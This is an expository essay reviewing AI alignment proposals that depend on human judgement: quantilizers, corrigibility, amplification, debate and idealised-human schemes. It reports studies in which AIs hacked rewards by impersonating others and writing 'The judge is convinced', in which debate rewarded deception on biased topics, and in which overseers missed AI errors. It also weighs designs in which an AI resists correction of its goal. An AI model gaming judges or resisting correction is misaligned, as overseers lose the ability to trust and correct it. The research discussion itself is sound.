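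Suppose the pool contains 10,000 houses, one of which is dangerous in a way that the ratings do not reflect. Picking at random from the whole pool would carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm. If q is 0.01, the quantilizer picks at random from the 100 highest-rated houses. If the dangerous house is among them, it has a 1 in 100 chance of being chosen. If the dangerous house had the highest rating of all, an AI that always picks the highest-rated house would be certain to choose it.

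The same reasoning works for any pool. A quantilizer can make an option at most 1/q times as likely as it would be in a random choice, so:

expected harm ≤ (expected harm of a random ordinary option) / q

With q = 0.01 and a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, the risk is therefore at most 1 in 100. This limit applies even if nobody can recognise the harmful options, or if their designer made them as attractive as possible, provided they are still no more than 1 in 10,000 of the pool. A smaller q gives better-rated options but less protection. With q = 0.0001, the limit in this example is 1, so it gives no protection.

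A quantilizer can also choose better options on average than picking the highest-rated one. In the earlier example, where one option in a thousand has a trick that raises its rating by 20, the highest-rated of 1,000 options had an expected value of about 1.0. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 and a large pool of such options picks one with the trick 10 percent of the time. Its other picks are usually good, so its expected value is about 1.7.

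People often limit their searches, for example by taking the first flat that suits them instead of viewing every flat in the city. An AI could do something similar for them by recommending one of the better ordinary options. The person would not need any training or willpower, so this technique is easier to apply to human weaknesses than inoculation is.

Users could still undo the protection by asking again. In the earlier example, each recommendation has a 10 percent chance of containing the trick. A user who asks for ten recommendations has a 65 percent chance of seeing the trick at least once, and will almost certainly prefer an option that contains it. Risk also accumulates over repeated decisions. If each decision has a 1 in 100 chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm in 100 decisions is about 63 percent.

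The pool of options matters as well. People have lived in ordinary houses long enough to know how often the houses hurt them. Nobody has a similar record for ways of redesigning society or extending the human mind, and people might reject "ordinary" options there because they want something new. Companies also have a reason to make their AIs search harder, since a rival whose AI finds more appealing options may win their customers.

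### What each technique requires

Developers can retrain an AI system, copy it, restore an earlier version and inspect every number inside it, without needing its consent. Most of this is impossible with people, and some of what is possible would be unethical.

| Technique | What it requires with machines | Whether people permit it |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Retraining on thousands of attacks, and usually inspecting internals to find them. Resetting undoes any damage | Partly: willing people can take short lessons, but they forget them, and nobody can undo a successful attack |
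| Ensembles | Copying a design and training each copy differently | Yes: people already differ, so no copying is needed, but they must agree to be outvoted |
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs and asking for help | Inspecting internals or comparing inputs with the training data | Partly: people can agree to wait or defer, but nobody has a record of everything they have learned from |
| Limited search | Changing how the AI chooses options | Yes: the person stays the same, but must accept less appealing options and not keep asking for more |

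Christiano told Dai that the solutions available for people are quite different from those for machine learning. The table supports this claim for adversarial training and detecting unfamiliar inputs, which depend heavily on access to a system's workings. Developers do not fully understand large networks, but they can calculate how each part affects the output.

People are also harder to test because they can't be reset. A developer can ask a network the same question in a thousand ways, restoring its original state each time. A person remembers earlier versions of the question, which affect their later answers, as the order of the trolley cases did.

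Some remedies for human safety problems have no obvious counterpart in machine learning. In the discussion of Dai's proposals, one commenter suggested changing the default settings of products that might manipulate people and giving wise people more influence, neither of which requires changing anyone's mind directly.

However, the difference has narrowed since Christiano raised his objection in 2018, when the debate was largely about image classifiers. A developer cannot explain a false dichotomy to an image classifier, but language models can follow written instructions, as people can. Plaut's team made models safer by telling them when to quit, without retraining them or inspecting their internals, and a hospital could give a new doctor much the same instruction.

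Christiano's objection is weakest against committees and limited search, because neither is meant to fix the person who judges. A committee uses the judgement its members already have, and limiting search reduces how often people must judge an option that an AI has selected for its appeal. For example, the woman choosing a house may always forget about her knees when she looks at the drawings, but her AI does not have to search a million designs for the one that most makes her forget them.

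## Alignment methods that depend on safe humans

An AI that picks from a pool of ordinary houses still needs someone to say what counts as ordinary. Most proposals for aligning AIs more capable than people leave such decisions to a person. Corrigibility relies on whoever gives the corrections. Amplification and debate, two ways to supervise an AI whose work is too difficult to check directly, rely on whoever combines the answers or picks the winner.

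### When the person giving corrections changes

Suppose a man has a corrigible AI that manages his money. In January he tells it never to give anything to a certain sect. By June the sect has won him over, and he tells the AI to hand over everything and forget the earlier instruction. The AI may warn him, but if it refuses, it is not corrigible. Because a corrigible AI accepts its owner's corrections even after the owner has been corrupted, Dai wrote that corrigibility is in some ways opposed to safety.

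An AI that kept following the January instruction would have the opposite weakness. If the man had been prejudiced in January and had since learned better, the AI would go on enforcing his prejudice.

Nobody knows the real probabilities, but suppose an AI has a 30 percent chance of starting out with badly mistaken values, and its owner's values have a 10 percent chance of becoming corrupted. If an uncorrupted owner always corrects the AI's mistakes, a corrigible AI ends up with bad values 10 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for an AI that refuses all corrections, so corrigibility is clearly better. But if the AI itself raises the owner's chance of corruption to 40 percent, for example by giving him sudden power, refusing corrections becomes safer.

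Christiano argued that corrigibility tends to repair itself. An AI that knows only roughly what its overseer wants will still know that she wants it to understand her better, so it will help improve its successors. This works well if what she wants stays sensible, but if her values change for the worse, the AI will learn the new ones just as carefully.

A commenter replied to Dai that an AI can be corrigible to anyone its designers choose. On this view, corrigibility and safety do not conflict, but people in the real world may be the wrong people to obey, and the AI could instead be corrigible to an idealised human in a safe setting.

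Dai thought some tension would remain, since even idealised humans may not be perfectly safe. He also thought corrigibility conflicts with transparency between AIs, and so with cooperation. Presumably an AI is a less reliable partner if its owner can change its goals after it makes a promise.

The reply also has a drawback for the actual owner. Dai said that an AI serving idealised humans should resist attempts by real ones to change its ultimate goal, because the real ones might be corrupted in ways it cannot yet detect. That would protect the man's money from the sect. But if the designers had described the idealised human wrongly, the AI would also resist people who tried to correct the mistake.

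### How amplification answers a question

Christiano's approach to intent alignment, amplification, builds a stronger overseer by letting a person split a question into parts and pass them to AI assistants. Suppose a user called Alice asks whether she should take a job in another city. The overseer, who works for the developer, has to decide what the AI should say to Alice. She asks her assistants four questions:

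1. How much better off would Alice be after tax and rent?
2. What has she said she cares about, and how would the move affect it?
3. What should she know that she has not asked about?
4. Would any way of wording the reply push her towards one choice?

An assistant can split its question again. The one answering the first question might ask other copies of itself about the salary, the tax and the rent. The assistants report that Alice would have £300 more a month, that she visits her father every Sunday and would live four hours away from him, that the contract has a six-month trial period, and that opening with the money might make it seem more important than it is to her. The overseer combines these answers into a reply.

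The developer then trains a new AI to give such replies without splitting the question. In the next round, the overseer uses the new AI as her assistant, so each of her four questions gets an answer as good as a whole team could previously give. After five rounds, one reply imitates the work of 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 people, each handling one small question.

This method is attractive partly because the AI learns to imitate the overseer. Unlike RLHF, imitation gives the AI no extra reward for finding an answer that the overseer overrates.

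However, the method needs an overseer who very rarely makes serious mistakes. If each of the 1,365 steps has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one is 74 percent. Keeping that chance below 1 percent would require each step to fail less than once in about 136,000 times. Asking every question three times and taking the majority answer would reduce the chance from 74 percent to about 0.4 percent, but only if the attempts fail independently. Copies of an AI that learned from the same overseer probably share her blind spots. A misleading answer deep in the tree can also persuade whoever reads it, so the error spreads upwards.

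### What help from an AI does to judgement

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested something similar to one step of amplification. They asked 416 people to judge 3,957 items, such as whether a robot's plan was safe or an AI was lying, and took the most common answer among three people for each item. In one version, an AI split the task into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. In another, an AI suggested three possible answers with short reasons.

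| | No help | Task split by an AI | Three suggested answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 62.5% | 64.5% | 61.7% |
| Right when the AI alone was wrong | 36–37% | 21.8% | 20.6% |
| Spotted an unsafe plan (detailed robot tasks) | 89.7% | 84.9% | 81.2% |

People with help agreed with the AI more often, which made them more accurate when it was right. But they also caught fewer of its mistakes, which is what an overseer is there to do. The researchers recruited people for each version in separate studies and could not establish that the assignment was random, so something other than the help may explain part of the difference.

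Amplification may avoid some of this, because the overseer does the splitting herself. In the experiment, the AI left people little to do. On one set of questions about different cultures, it had already filled in 96 percent of the parts.

Splitting a question into parts can also leave out what the question was meant to find out. Shi and colleagues describe earlier work by Xu and colleagues in which splitting helped people check facts but failed completely at detecting deception. The parts covered the topic of a conversation, but nobody was asked whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. In Alice's case, each assistant could answer honestly while the reply as a whole steered her towards the job.

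### The overseer and the user

Christiano pointed out that people have two separate roles in amplification. The overseer shows the AI how to reason helpfully, because nobody can yet write this as a program. The user is the person the finished AI serves, and what counts as help depends on what she really wants. He imagined the two as something like a Google engineer and a visitor to Google's website, respectively.

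An overseer's lapses of attention and bad reasoning matter because the AI copies them. Her motives matter too, since she may care more about her employer than about Alice. Developers can choose and train overseers, and design the process to tolerate their remaining mistakes. Christiano thought developers would have to do this for intent alignment to work at all, because most human weaknesses clearly cannot be removed.

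Dai mostly wrote about the user's weaknesses, such as values that power or manipulation can corrupt. Better overseers don't fix these weaknesses, and the developer can't replace Alice with a trained supervisor, because the AI is supposed to find out what Alice wants. Christiano suggested studying how people can deliberate well and what corrupts their values, and building AIs that are particularly good at helping people clarify what they want. He expected AIs to do most of this work eventually, but thought a lot of damage could happen first.

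Dai was surprised by the distinction because Christiano's main article on corrigibility had mentioned only one person, who both trained the AI and received its help. Christiano explained that the overseer would ask what the AI should do to be corrigible to Alice. Dai objected that this stretched the meaning of "corrigible", because Google's AI would not let Alice modify it or shut it down and would not tell her how to hack into a bank. He proposed calling the AI "helpful to the extent allowed by Google policies" instead.

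This matters for human safety problems because an overseer can protect users from themselves. She could teach the AI to ask whether people are ready for a technology before it helps to build one. Shah hoped for something like this, with AIs learning the habits of thought of highly trained supervisors. Dai pointed out that the supervisors would also have to stop everyone else from running an AI without such training. He thought this would give them great power, and that it would be hard to find training that reliably kept them from being corrupted. Shah agreed this was a potential problem but was not sure it ruled out the idea.

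### Showing the overseer less

A developer could make the overseer harder to mislead by showing her only small, simple questions, which researchers call low-bandwidth oversight. If she sees one word at a time from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are only 10,000 possible inputs, and the developer could check her response to every one. With two words there are 100 million, and with ten there are 10⁴⁰, which is too many for anyone to check. A single word also leaves much less room than a long message for flattery, a subtly false argument or a threat.

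An overseer who sees only small pieces of a task can use much less of what she knows. A translator who sees a whole letter can tell that a sentence is sarcastic because she has read thousands of letters, although she could not write down how she does it. If she sees only one word at a time, she can only follow instructions about what to do with each word. This makes her much safer from attack, but the AI learns little from her that it could not have learned from a dictionary and a rulebook.

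Alice's fourth question has the same difficulty. Whether a reply is manipulative depends on the whole reply and on what Alice is like, so an overseer who sees only fragments may be unable to judge it. To teach the AI to avoid manipulation, the overseer may have to see enough text that someone could manipulate her.

If people can break their skills down into small, explicit steps, a developer can have an AI that is both capable and hard to corrupt. A commenter in a discussion with Christiano pointed out that nobody knows whether enough small steps can answer every kind of question. Even if they can, some subjects may take far more steps than others, so the AI could be very good at some and poor at others. Competition makes it harder for a developer to limit what overseers see, because a rival that shows its overseers more may get a better translator sooner.

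### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable AIs defend opposing answers to a question, taking turns to argue and criticise each other. A judge decides which answer is right, and the developer rewards the winner in training. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the method assumes "that it is easier to argue for the truth than for a falsehood."

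The reason for this hope is that a liar has to defend every step of an argument, while an honest opponent can attack the weakest one. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of which is false, and the judge has time to check five. If she picks five at random, she has a 5 percent chance of checking the false one. If the opponent knows which step is false and points to it, she needs to check only that one. She still reads only part of the argument, but someone with a motive to find mistakes has chosen that part.

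In debate, the judge still has to recognise a mistake, as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out. If judges pick the true answer in 58 percent of debates on a subject, training favours honesty because honest arguments win more often, but if a common prejudice lowers this to 42 percent, training favours lying on that subject. A method that works on average can therefore teach an AI to deceive people on the subjects where they are easiest to deceive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) mentions a related idea from Irving and Askell, that debate only helps judges who already have a minimum level of ability.

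### Tests with human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on 507 human judges. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One pair was about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general subject, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

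Each judge chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. For comparison, some judges questioned a single AI that argued for the statement the researchers had assigned it.

| What the judges saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then a different question on the same subject | 50.6% | 58.4% |
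| One AI arguing for one side | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, with small groups' votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains in the first and last rows are unlikely to be due to chance, though the last comes from reanalysing the same people's answers in groups. The gain on a different question could easily be due to chance. The researchers used the single adviser to imitate RLHF, and it made people more confident without making them more accurate, which is a worrying result for RLHF.

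In the first row, the share of judges who were right rose from below half to above half, so a reward based on their verdicts would go from favoring falsehood to favoring truth. But there were only 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after, so the true figure after a debate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47 to 68 percent. When Carro and colleagues added the judges from an experiment on group discussion, 61.3 percent were right after the debate. Among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74 percent were right, which is encouraging but still leaves about a quarter of the confident judges wrong.

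Earlier tests had mixed results. Shah and colleagues report that short debates between people did not significantly help judges answer questions about long texts. They also report mostly negative results from an experiment in which AIs debated computer code in front of people who could not program. According to Carro and colleagues, debate has helped most when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. In a 2025 experiment by Rahman and colleagues on controversial claims, human judges started out more accurate than Carro's judges and gained less from debate.

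*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied AI judges on questions with checkable answers. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This makes sense, because a debater who knows no more than the judge can't point out anything the judge would miss. Debate about values would have the same limit if the AIs are no better than people at recognising moral mistakes.

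The AIs in Carro's experiment had not trained on the judges' verdicts, so they could not learn which tricks work. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train AIs on verdicts in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, but the judge was another AI. When the AI had no opponent, it learned to impersonate others and to write comments such as "The judge is convinced". Debate reduced such behaviour compared with ordinary training. An extra turn for rebuttal nearly made up for using a weaker judge, but the second debater also swayed that judge easily. Nobody seems to have published the same experiment with human judges, who would have to give a great many verdicts.

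Carro and colleagues also found some evidence against the assumption that truth has an advantage. They gave copies of one AI model different beliefs and had them discuss a debate in groups of three. Judges who alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8 percent of the time, while judges who alone held the wrong answer gave it up 17.7 percent of the time. In groups of different models, the pattern reversed (18.7 and 25.8 percent). We can't learn much about people from either result, but both concern what happens when judges start to persuade one another after a debate.

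All of these tests used questions with known answers, so the experimenters could tell when debate had helped. Debating a question without a known answer, such as whether Dai's player may delete the creatures, might well make the judges more confident and more united, but the experimenters could not tell whether the judges had also become more correct.

### Five weak points in human supervision

Irving, who helped to propose debate, now works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. With Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and two others, he wrote the 2026 paper *AI alignment is a human problem*. The paper argues that alignment is largely a human problem because every stage of training depends on people's judgement. People choose the data, rate the answers, audit the finished system and monitor it in use. Yet researchers have hardly examined how people form these judgements.

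The paper names five bottlenecks in human supervision and calls for research on each. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (2026), a workshop proposal by some of the same people, includes questions that bear on several of these bottlenecks. The examples in the table are only illustrations.

| Bottleneck | Example | Research that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Biased and context-sensitive judgement | A mediocre answer gets a high rating because the one beside it is worse | *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* asks what human feedback really measures and how to correct its biases |
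| Plural and contested values | Raters disagree about assisted dying, and the AI learns the majority's view | *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* asks how to align AI when values differ between cultures and change over time |
| Limited attention and throughput | An AI takes 2,000 actions a day, which at 30 seconds each would take almost 17 hours to check | Shi and colleagues recommend judging each form of help by the time it takes as well as its accuracy |
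| Limited counterfactual reasoning | A user is grateful for advice but cannot tell how things would have gone without it | An experiment could give people different advice at random and ask each group to predict how the other fared |
| Expertise-limited verification | A supervisor who cannot follow a proof approves it because it looks professional | *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* asks how weaker agents can supervise stronger ones |

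Voudouris and colleagues accept much of what Dai said safety researchers were ignoring in 2018. But most of their bottlenecks limit how well an overseer can check an AI's work, while Dai was more worried about a user whose values have gone wrong and whose judgement the AI follows perfectly. The workshop proposal comes closer to his concern with its questions about how talking to AIs changes people's values and what alignment should do about it.

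### Faster progress on what is easy to check

Dai's third idea in his 2018 posts was that some approaches to alignment may speed up some kinds of intellectual progress much more than others. He explained this with the polynomial hierarchy, which computer scientists use to sort problems by how hard they are to solve and check.

The bottom level contains problems that a computer can solve quickly, such as adding up a bill. The next level contains problems whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. Finding a school timetable without clashes can take a very long time, but anyone can check a finished one.

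A school with 50 teachers might need a timetable that works whichever ten of them fall ill. There are about 10 billion such groups, so even checking a finished timetable is a huge task. It is harder still to find a timetable such that, whoever falls ill, there is a replacement plan that works whichever rooms flood. Each new level of difficulty adds another "for every" or "there is". Most computer scientists believe that the levels differ in difficulty, though nobody has proved it.

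If people train an AI by approving its work, it will improve fastest where they can tell good work from bad. A weapon design is fairly easy to check because engineers can test it, but a moral theory is harder to check because it has to survive every objection, including those nobody has thought of yet. Dai suspected that philosophical progress might lie high in the hierarchy or outside it, or that people might not know how to state it as a problem an AI could work on.

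In theory, debate reduces this imbalance. If one AI claims that its timetable can cope with any ten absences, the other can name ten that would break it, and the judge needs to check only those. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that perfect debaters could settle problems on every level of the hierarchy before a judge who can do only quick checks. But the judge has to be able to settle the last step. She can do this for the timetable by looking for a clash, but in philosophy people often disagree about whether an objection succeeds even after they have fully understood it.

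*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a similar problem in safety research. It argues that much alignment work consists of "fuzzy" tasks, where human approval does not show that an answer is correct. An AI that took over this research could therefore make systematic mistakes that nobody noticed. Debate may not help if people cannot tell how much the pieces of evidence depend on one another. For example, ten safety tests that share a flaw may look like ten independent reasons for confidence.

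Dai's toy case of an obedient AI that is good mainly at designing nuclear weapons shows how speeding everything up can still do harm. Suppose that without AI, a country would need 20 years to develop the weapons and the world would need 15 years to work out how to control them, so the controls would arrive five years before the weapons. If AI makes weapons research ten times as fast but work on controls only 1.2 times as fast, the weapons take 2 years and the controls 12.5. Both arrive sooner, but the world has to survive more than ten years with the weapons and without the controls.

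A commenter doubted that this could happen with an aligned AI, because such an AI would be corrigible and people who disliked the imbalance could tell it to stop designing weapons and work on something else. This would probably be enough if the AI had a single owner who saw the danger in time. But in Dai's example, more than one nation has the AI, and a nation that corrects its own copy has no guarantee that its rivals will do the same. Telling the AI to work on controls also does not make it good at that work.

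The commenter also argued that even if developers chose an alignment method that favoured philosophy over weapons, a corrigible AI might soon acquire weapons skills because its user wanted them. Dai agreed that this was an issue. One possible solution would be an AI that could not add those skills later, though it would be less corrigible because it could not make a change its user asked for. Another would be an aligned AI that was especially good at coordination.

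In a separate discussion, Christiano made a more hopeful argument. The commenter zhukeepa had claimed that even a corrigible AI would cause a catastrophe by default if it was not good enough at working out what is right. Christiano answered that an AI needs little philosophical skill to notice when a decision is important. It can see that a binding agreement would restrict all its later actions, even if only a very sophisticated thinker could tell which agreements are good, and it can then consult its owner before signing.

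This would prevent many careless mistakes, but the owner may be no better at philosophy than the AI. One of Christiano's examples was an AI that does not understand consciousness and, under pressure from competitors, runs simulations that people would later regard as a catastrophe of suffering. A corrigible AI could stop and ask whether to run them. Its owner would then face much the same question as the player in Dai's game, while a competitor was catching up.

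## Idealised humans and other ways around human error

The owner in that position needs advice from someone more reliable than himself. Dai suggested that an AI could ultimately answer to idealised humans instead. His example was a whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of somebody's brain that thinks as the person would. It would live with other emulations in a familiar and supportive virtual world, where new technology could not surprise them and hostile AIs could not reach them.

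Dai calls this idea a hybrid approach and wrote that the dangers of accidental corruption and deliberate manipulation helped motivate it. The AI still learns from living people, but only as a means to an end.

### How the hybrid would work

The designers first give the AI a final goal that refers to what a group of idealised humans would conclude in reflective equilibrium. People reach reflective equilibrium when they have adjusted their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two agree. To calculate these conclusions directly, the AI would have to simulate many brains through years or centuries of discussion, which is impractical. The designers therefore give it the hint that it can learn a lot about what idealised humans would conclude from actual ones. It can imitate them, ask them questions, and infer their values from their behaviour. If these people later become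 corrupted, the AI may by then be powerful enough to work from the final goal without them. Dai credited a hint from Vladimir Nesov for leading him to this idea.

Similarly, an executor carrying out a dead woman's wishes asks her children what she would have wanted, because they knew her. If he learns that a property developer has bribed them, he can rely on her letters instead. A corrigible AI is more like an executor who works for the children and has to sell her meadow if they tell him to.

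Shah at first took the proposal to mean that the AI would stop trusting living people once they began to contradict one another. Dai replied that the AI should start estimating the idealised humans' conclusions as soon as it can, because if everyone became corrupted in the same direction, they would still agree and the AI would get no warning.

In another discussion, someone asked Dai whether his arguments against corrigibility applied equally to his own proposal. He thought they didn't, because a sufficiently powerful AI with the right final goal could later undo the corruption, perhaps by superhuman persuasion. The other person asked why, if the hybrid approach was the most promising, a corrigible AI and its overseer could not adopt it together. They could, but only while the overseer still had good judgement. Dai's remedy is also uncomfortable for the people it is meant to rescue, because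 they could not easily distinguish it from another attack.

### The cost of protecting the goal

Until the AI can do without living people, it has to resist their attempts to change its final goal, even if the designers made a mistake in it.

Suppose the designers decide that a supportive virtual world should contain no bereavement. The idealised humans, who have never lost anyone, might conclude that death hardly matters. Living people would object, but the AI would have no obvious way to tell their objection from the kind of pressure it is supposed to resist.

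The designers could compromise by accepting corrections for a few years and then locking the goal. Suppose their description of the idealised humans has a 30 percent chance of containing a serious mistake, and people who look for the mistake have a 50 percent chance of finding it each year. Each year there is also a 2 percent chance that people become corrupted and rewrite the goal for the worse. The table shows the chance that the AI ends up with a bad goal.

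| Years before the goal is locked | Chance of a bad goal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |

These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The best time to lock the goal comes later if people find mistakes more slowly, and sooner if AI corrupts people faster. Some mistakes may also be impossible to find until the AI has acted on them.

### Two ways to predict what idealised humans would say

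One commenter sketched two ways to build such an AI from existing ideas. The first uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to statements, such as claims about the quadrillionth digit of pi, before anyone has finished the long calculations that would settle them. It works like a betting market in which no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

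In the commenter's design, a computer slowly runs the simulation of idealised humans. It supplies the market with what they have said so far, along with what living people are saying. The AI uses the market's prices to estimate what the idealised humans will say later. Suppose the simulation has reached its third year, and the AI needs to estimate what the idealised humans will think in year 100 about the creatures in Dai's game. If they have usually come to agree with living doctors about pain, traders who bet on the doctors' opinions will have made money, so those opinions will have more influence on the price.

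If the doctors later become corrupted, traders who rely on them should start to lose, but only once the simulation reaches a question that the corruption affects. The AI could act on bad estimates for a long time before then. Logical induction also guarantees good prices only in the long run, which may be too late for a decision about the creatures.

In the commenter's other design, which uses amplification, everyone in the process tries to predict what a set of idealised humans would answer. They can run small simulations or consult living people. Before relying on a living person, they ask how that person's circumstances differ from those of the idealised humans and whether anything has compromised the information.

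This is somewhat easier for the overseer than consulting her own values. A gambler who wants to place a bet can often predict that a calmer person would advise against it. But the overseer is also a living person, and if she shares the corruption, she may not see anything to correct for.

### Whether idealised humans would judge better

Shah thought that in many situations he would trust the people in them more than idealised humans considering them from afar. He gave the example of the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who thought waterboarding was an acceptable way to interrogate people, then agreed to undergo it and quickly changed his mind. Hitchens must have known beforehand that it was very unpleasant, but he still seems to have learned something from the experience. Shah saw a similar danger in charities that decide from a distance what is good for the people they help.

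Christiano answered that idealised humans can have any experience they think would improve their views. Living people have less choice, because practical limits and competition decide much of what they go through. Dai added that idealised humans could put off strange experiences until they had worked out how to have them safely. Shah accepted this and withdrew his objection.

He still suspected that someone in a comfortable virtual world would choose not to be waterboarded, even if the experience was important for deciding what should happen to somebody else. Dai had raised a related worry that, if people would still be selfish after reflecting, an idealised woman might look after herself instead of the living woman she is supposed to speak for. For example, she might ask the AI to spend its computing power on enlarging her virtual world.

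Vladimir Slepnev pointed out that idealised humans might conclude that they are probably in a simulation and behave differently, for example by giving whatever answers they thought would keep it running. Christiano acknowledged that idealisation may unavoidably distort people in ways like this. The designers could tell the idealised humans the truth from the start, but those humans would then know that their conclusions govern a powerful AI. That is enormous power, and even a little power led many of the Swiss students to break their own standards.

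The safe setting might also be unfamiliar. In 2012, Christiano imagined putting a person in a fairly benign simulated environment to work out what they really valued. That environment would still be very different from any in which people are known to have made philosophical progress. People have made that progress among rivals, students and critics, and often in response to events nobody would have chosen.

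Another commenter thought that, leaving costs aside, idealised humans would usually be worse than real ones. The idealised humans may be based on slightly inaccurate predictions of how people behave, or stay sane for only an hour at a time. They are useful because an AI can consult them when it cannot consult real people. The commenter hoped that inaccurate models in a good enough environment could design more accurate ones, so that the early errors would not affect the eventual outcome.

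This would work if each generation removed more errors than it added. Halving the errors each generation would reduce them to about a thousandth after ten generations, while increasing them by a tenth each generation would make them 2.6 times as large. A model is probably better at correcting some faults than others. One with a poor memory would notice that it kept forgetting things, but one with slightly too little compassion might not notice anything missing.

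### Which idealisation to use

Even with perfect models, the designers would have to choose among many ways to idealise a person. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, they would value it after some process of idealisation. The view works well for simple mistakes. Carlsmith imagines Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy and does not know that it is a robot without feelings. If he knew, he would stop caring about its happiness.

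Most of idealisation is harder than this, because people's values are a jumble of conflicting desires, habits and intuitions, which the process is supposed to make consistent. The result defines the person's values, so nobody can check it against an independent answer to see whether the process was good.

One option is to give the person all the relevant information. But suppose a novel contains no falsehoods and regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about it may regard it as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it would say it had revealed a better way to live. Full information seems to require reading the novel, and someone who read it first might end up with different values from someone who read it last. Facts alone also cannot settle a conflict between two things a person values for their own sake.

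A being that could hold all this information would hardly be human. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain. Its ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny machines, which it says is a bit like happiness but probably not conscious. Carlsmith would be drawn to a world of happy puppies, but his counterpart tells him this would be a terrible mistake. It is hard to say whether the counterpart has recognised something valuable or its values have become alien to his.

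We could let each person choose how to be idealised, but people have conflicting wishes about this too, and their choice might depend on the weather or what they had for breakfast. Some would choose badly, for example by fixing their beliefs before they had learned very much. Following the choice they would make if they were idealised is circular, because we would first have to choose how to idealise them. They might also approve of a bad process after going through it, just as someone whom a machine had brainwashed into valuing only paperclips might approve of the brainwashing.

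Checking the process more thoroughly does not help either, because there is no natural place to stop. If ten copies of a person think about every step for a thousand years, a hundred copies could think about it for a million. Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves cannot settle what we should value unless we choose to let them, so we have to make some of the choices ourselves. He still sees some hope that different processes would reach similar conclusions, or at least agree on a good deal, since few of his possible selves would want to fill the universe with helium.

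This is a serious problem for Dai's proposal, since the AI would protect whichever idealisation its designers happened to pick. They could reduce the risk by specifying many idealisations and letting the AI take drastic action only when nearly all agree. The AI would then be most hesitant about unfamiliar questions, such as how to treat the creatures in the game, where hesitation may do harm.

### Teaching an AI to do philosophy

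Dai's more ambitious idea relies on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it succeed. People would work out what it means to do philosophy and teach an AI to do it. The AI would then work out what is good, so people would not have to. Dai thought this might be the only way to solve human safety problems fully.

Shah pointed out that people have tried for thousands of years to say what is good without reaching much agreement. He expected AIs to eventually become better philosophers than people, but thought it would be very hard to build one that outdid all this effort and was completely correct. Dai answered that thousands of years of human thought are a tiny fraction of the computation the universe could support. He added that people have put little effort into the question of what philosophy is, so it may be easier than it seems, and that an AI would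 not have to be completely correct to improve on human performance. Dai was pessimistic mainly because he expected someone to build an unsafe AI before anyone had worked this out.

The designers would need a way to recognise good philosophy. Dai described it as analytical or, more broadly, careful and sceptical philosophy. A critic replied that much academic philosophy is bad, partly because of who chooses to study each subject. For instance, most philosophers of religion believe in God, and most philosophers of aesthetics believe in objective beauty. The critic added that even the leading figure on LessWrong had not been careful enough about the main focus of his own work.

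Designers could use past moral progress to test an AI by training it only on texts written before 1700 and seeing whether its reasoning led it to condemn slavery. If it did not, they would have good reason to distrust it. If it did, they would know that it could reach conclusions people accept now, but not whether it could find the mistakes people are still making.

One of Dai's critics suggested that an AI might only need to defer to human views about philosophy, with a rough understanding of how people want to reflect and how they want to handle their uncertainty in the meantime. This is much easier to achieve, but people would still have to do the philosophy themselves.

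### Supervisors and ordinary users

Shah hoped to deal with human weaknesses by training the people who supervise AIs. He suggested they might need to be more cautious over longer periods and more humble about facts and morals. They would not have to approve every request, because each AI would learn to reason as its supervisors do.

An AI can only learn good judgement from supervisors who have it. Shah thought that good habits of reasoning would help protect supervisors from manipulation, but he did not claim that these habits would be enough. Dai's worry that such a powerful position could corrupt the supervisors also remains.

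Christiano preferred to help ordinary users think well. He suggested studying deliberation, building AIs that help people clarify what they want, and changing institutions, policies and default settings to make corruption less likely. Very wise people could also gain more influence, for instance by acquiring resources or earning trust.

He thought default settings could make a huge difference for people who have no strong views about how their preferences should change, or who cannot see how today's choices will affect them. For example, while the user who might get hooked on outrage is still calm, her app could ask whether she wants a limit on such content and make her wait a week before removing the limit. She could still change her mind, so no designer would have to know which of her selves is right. But the app's owner would lose views, and she might switch to a rival without the limit.

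| Approach | What has to go right | If most people's values become corrupted | If the designers made a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | The description of the idealised humans | The AI may be able to do without them | The AI resists attempts to correct it |
| Metaphilosophy | The account of good philosophical reasoning | The AI can reason independently of them | The AI corrects it only if its own reasoning reveals it |
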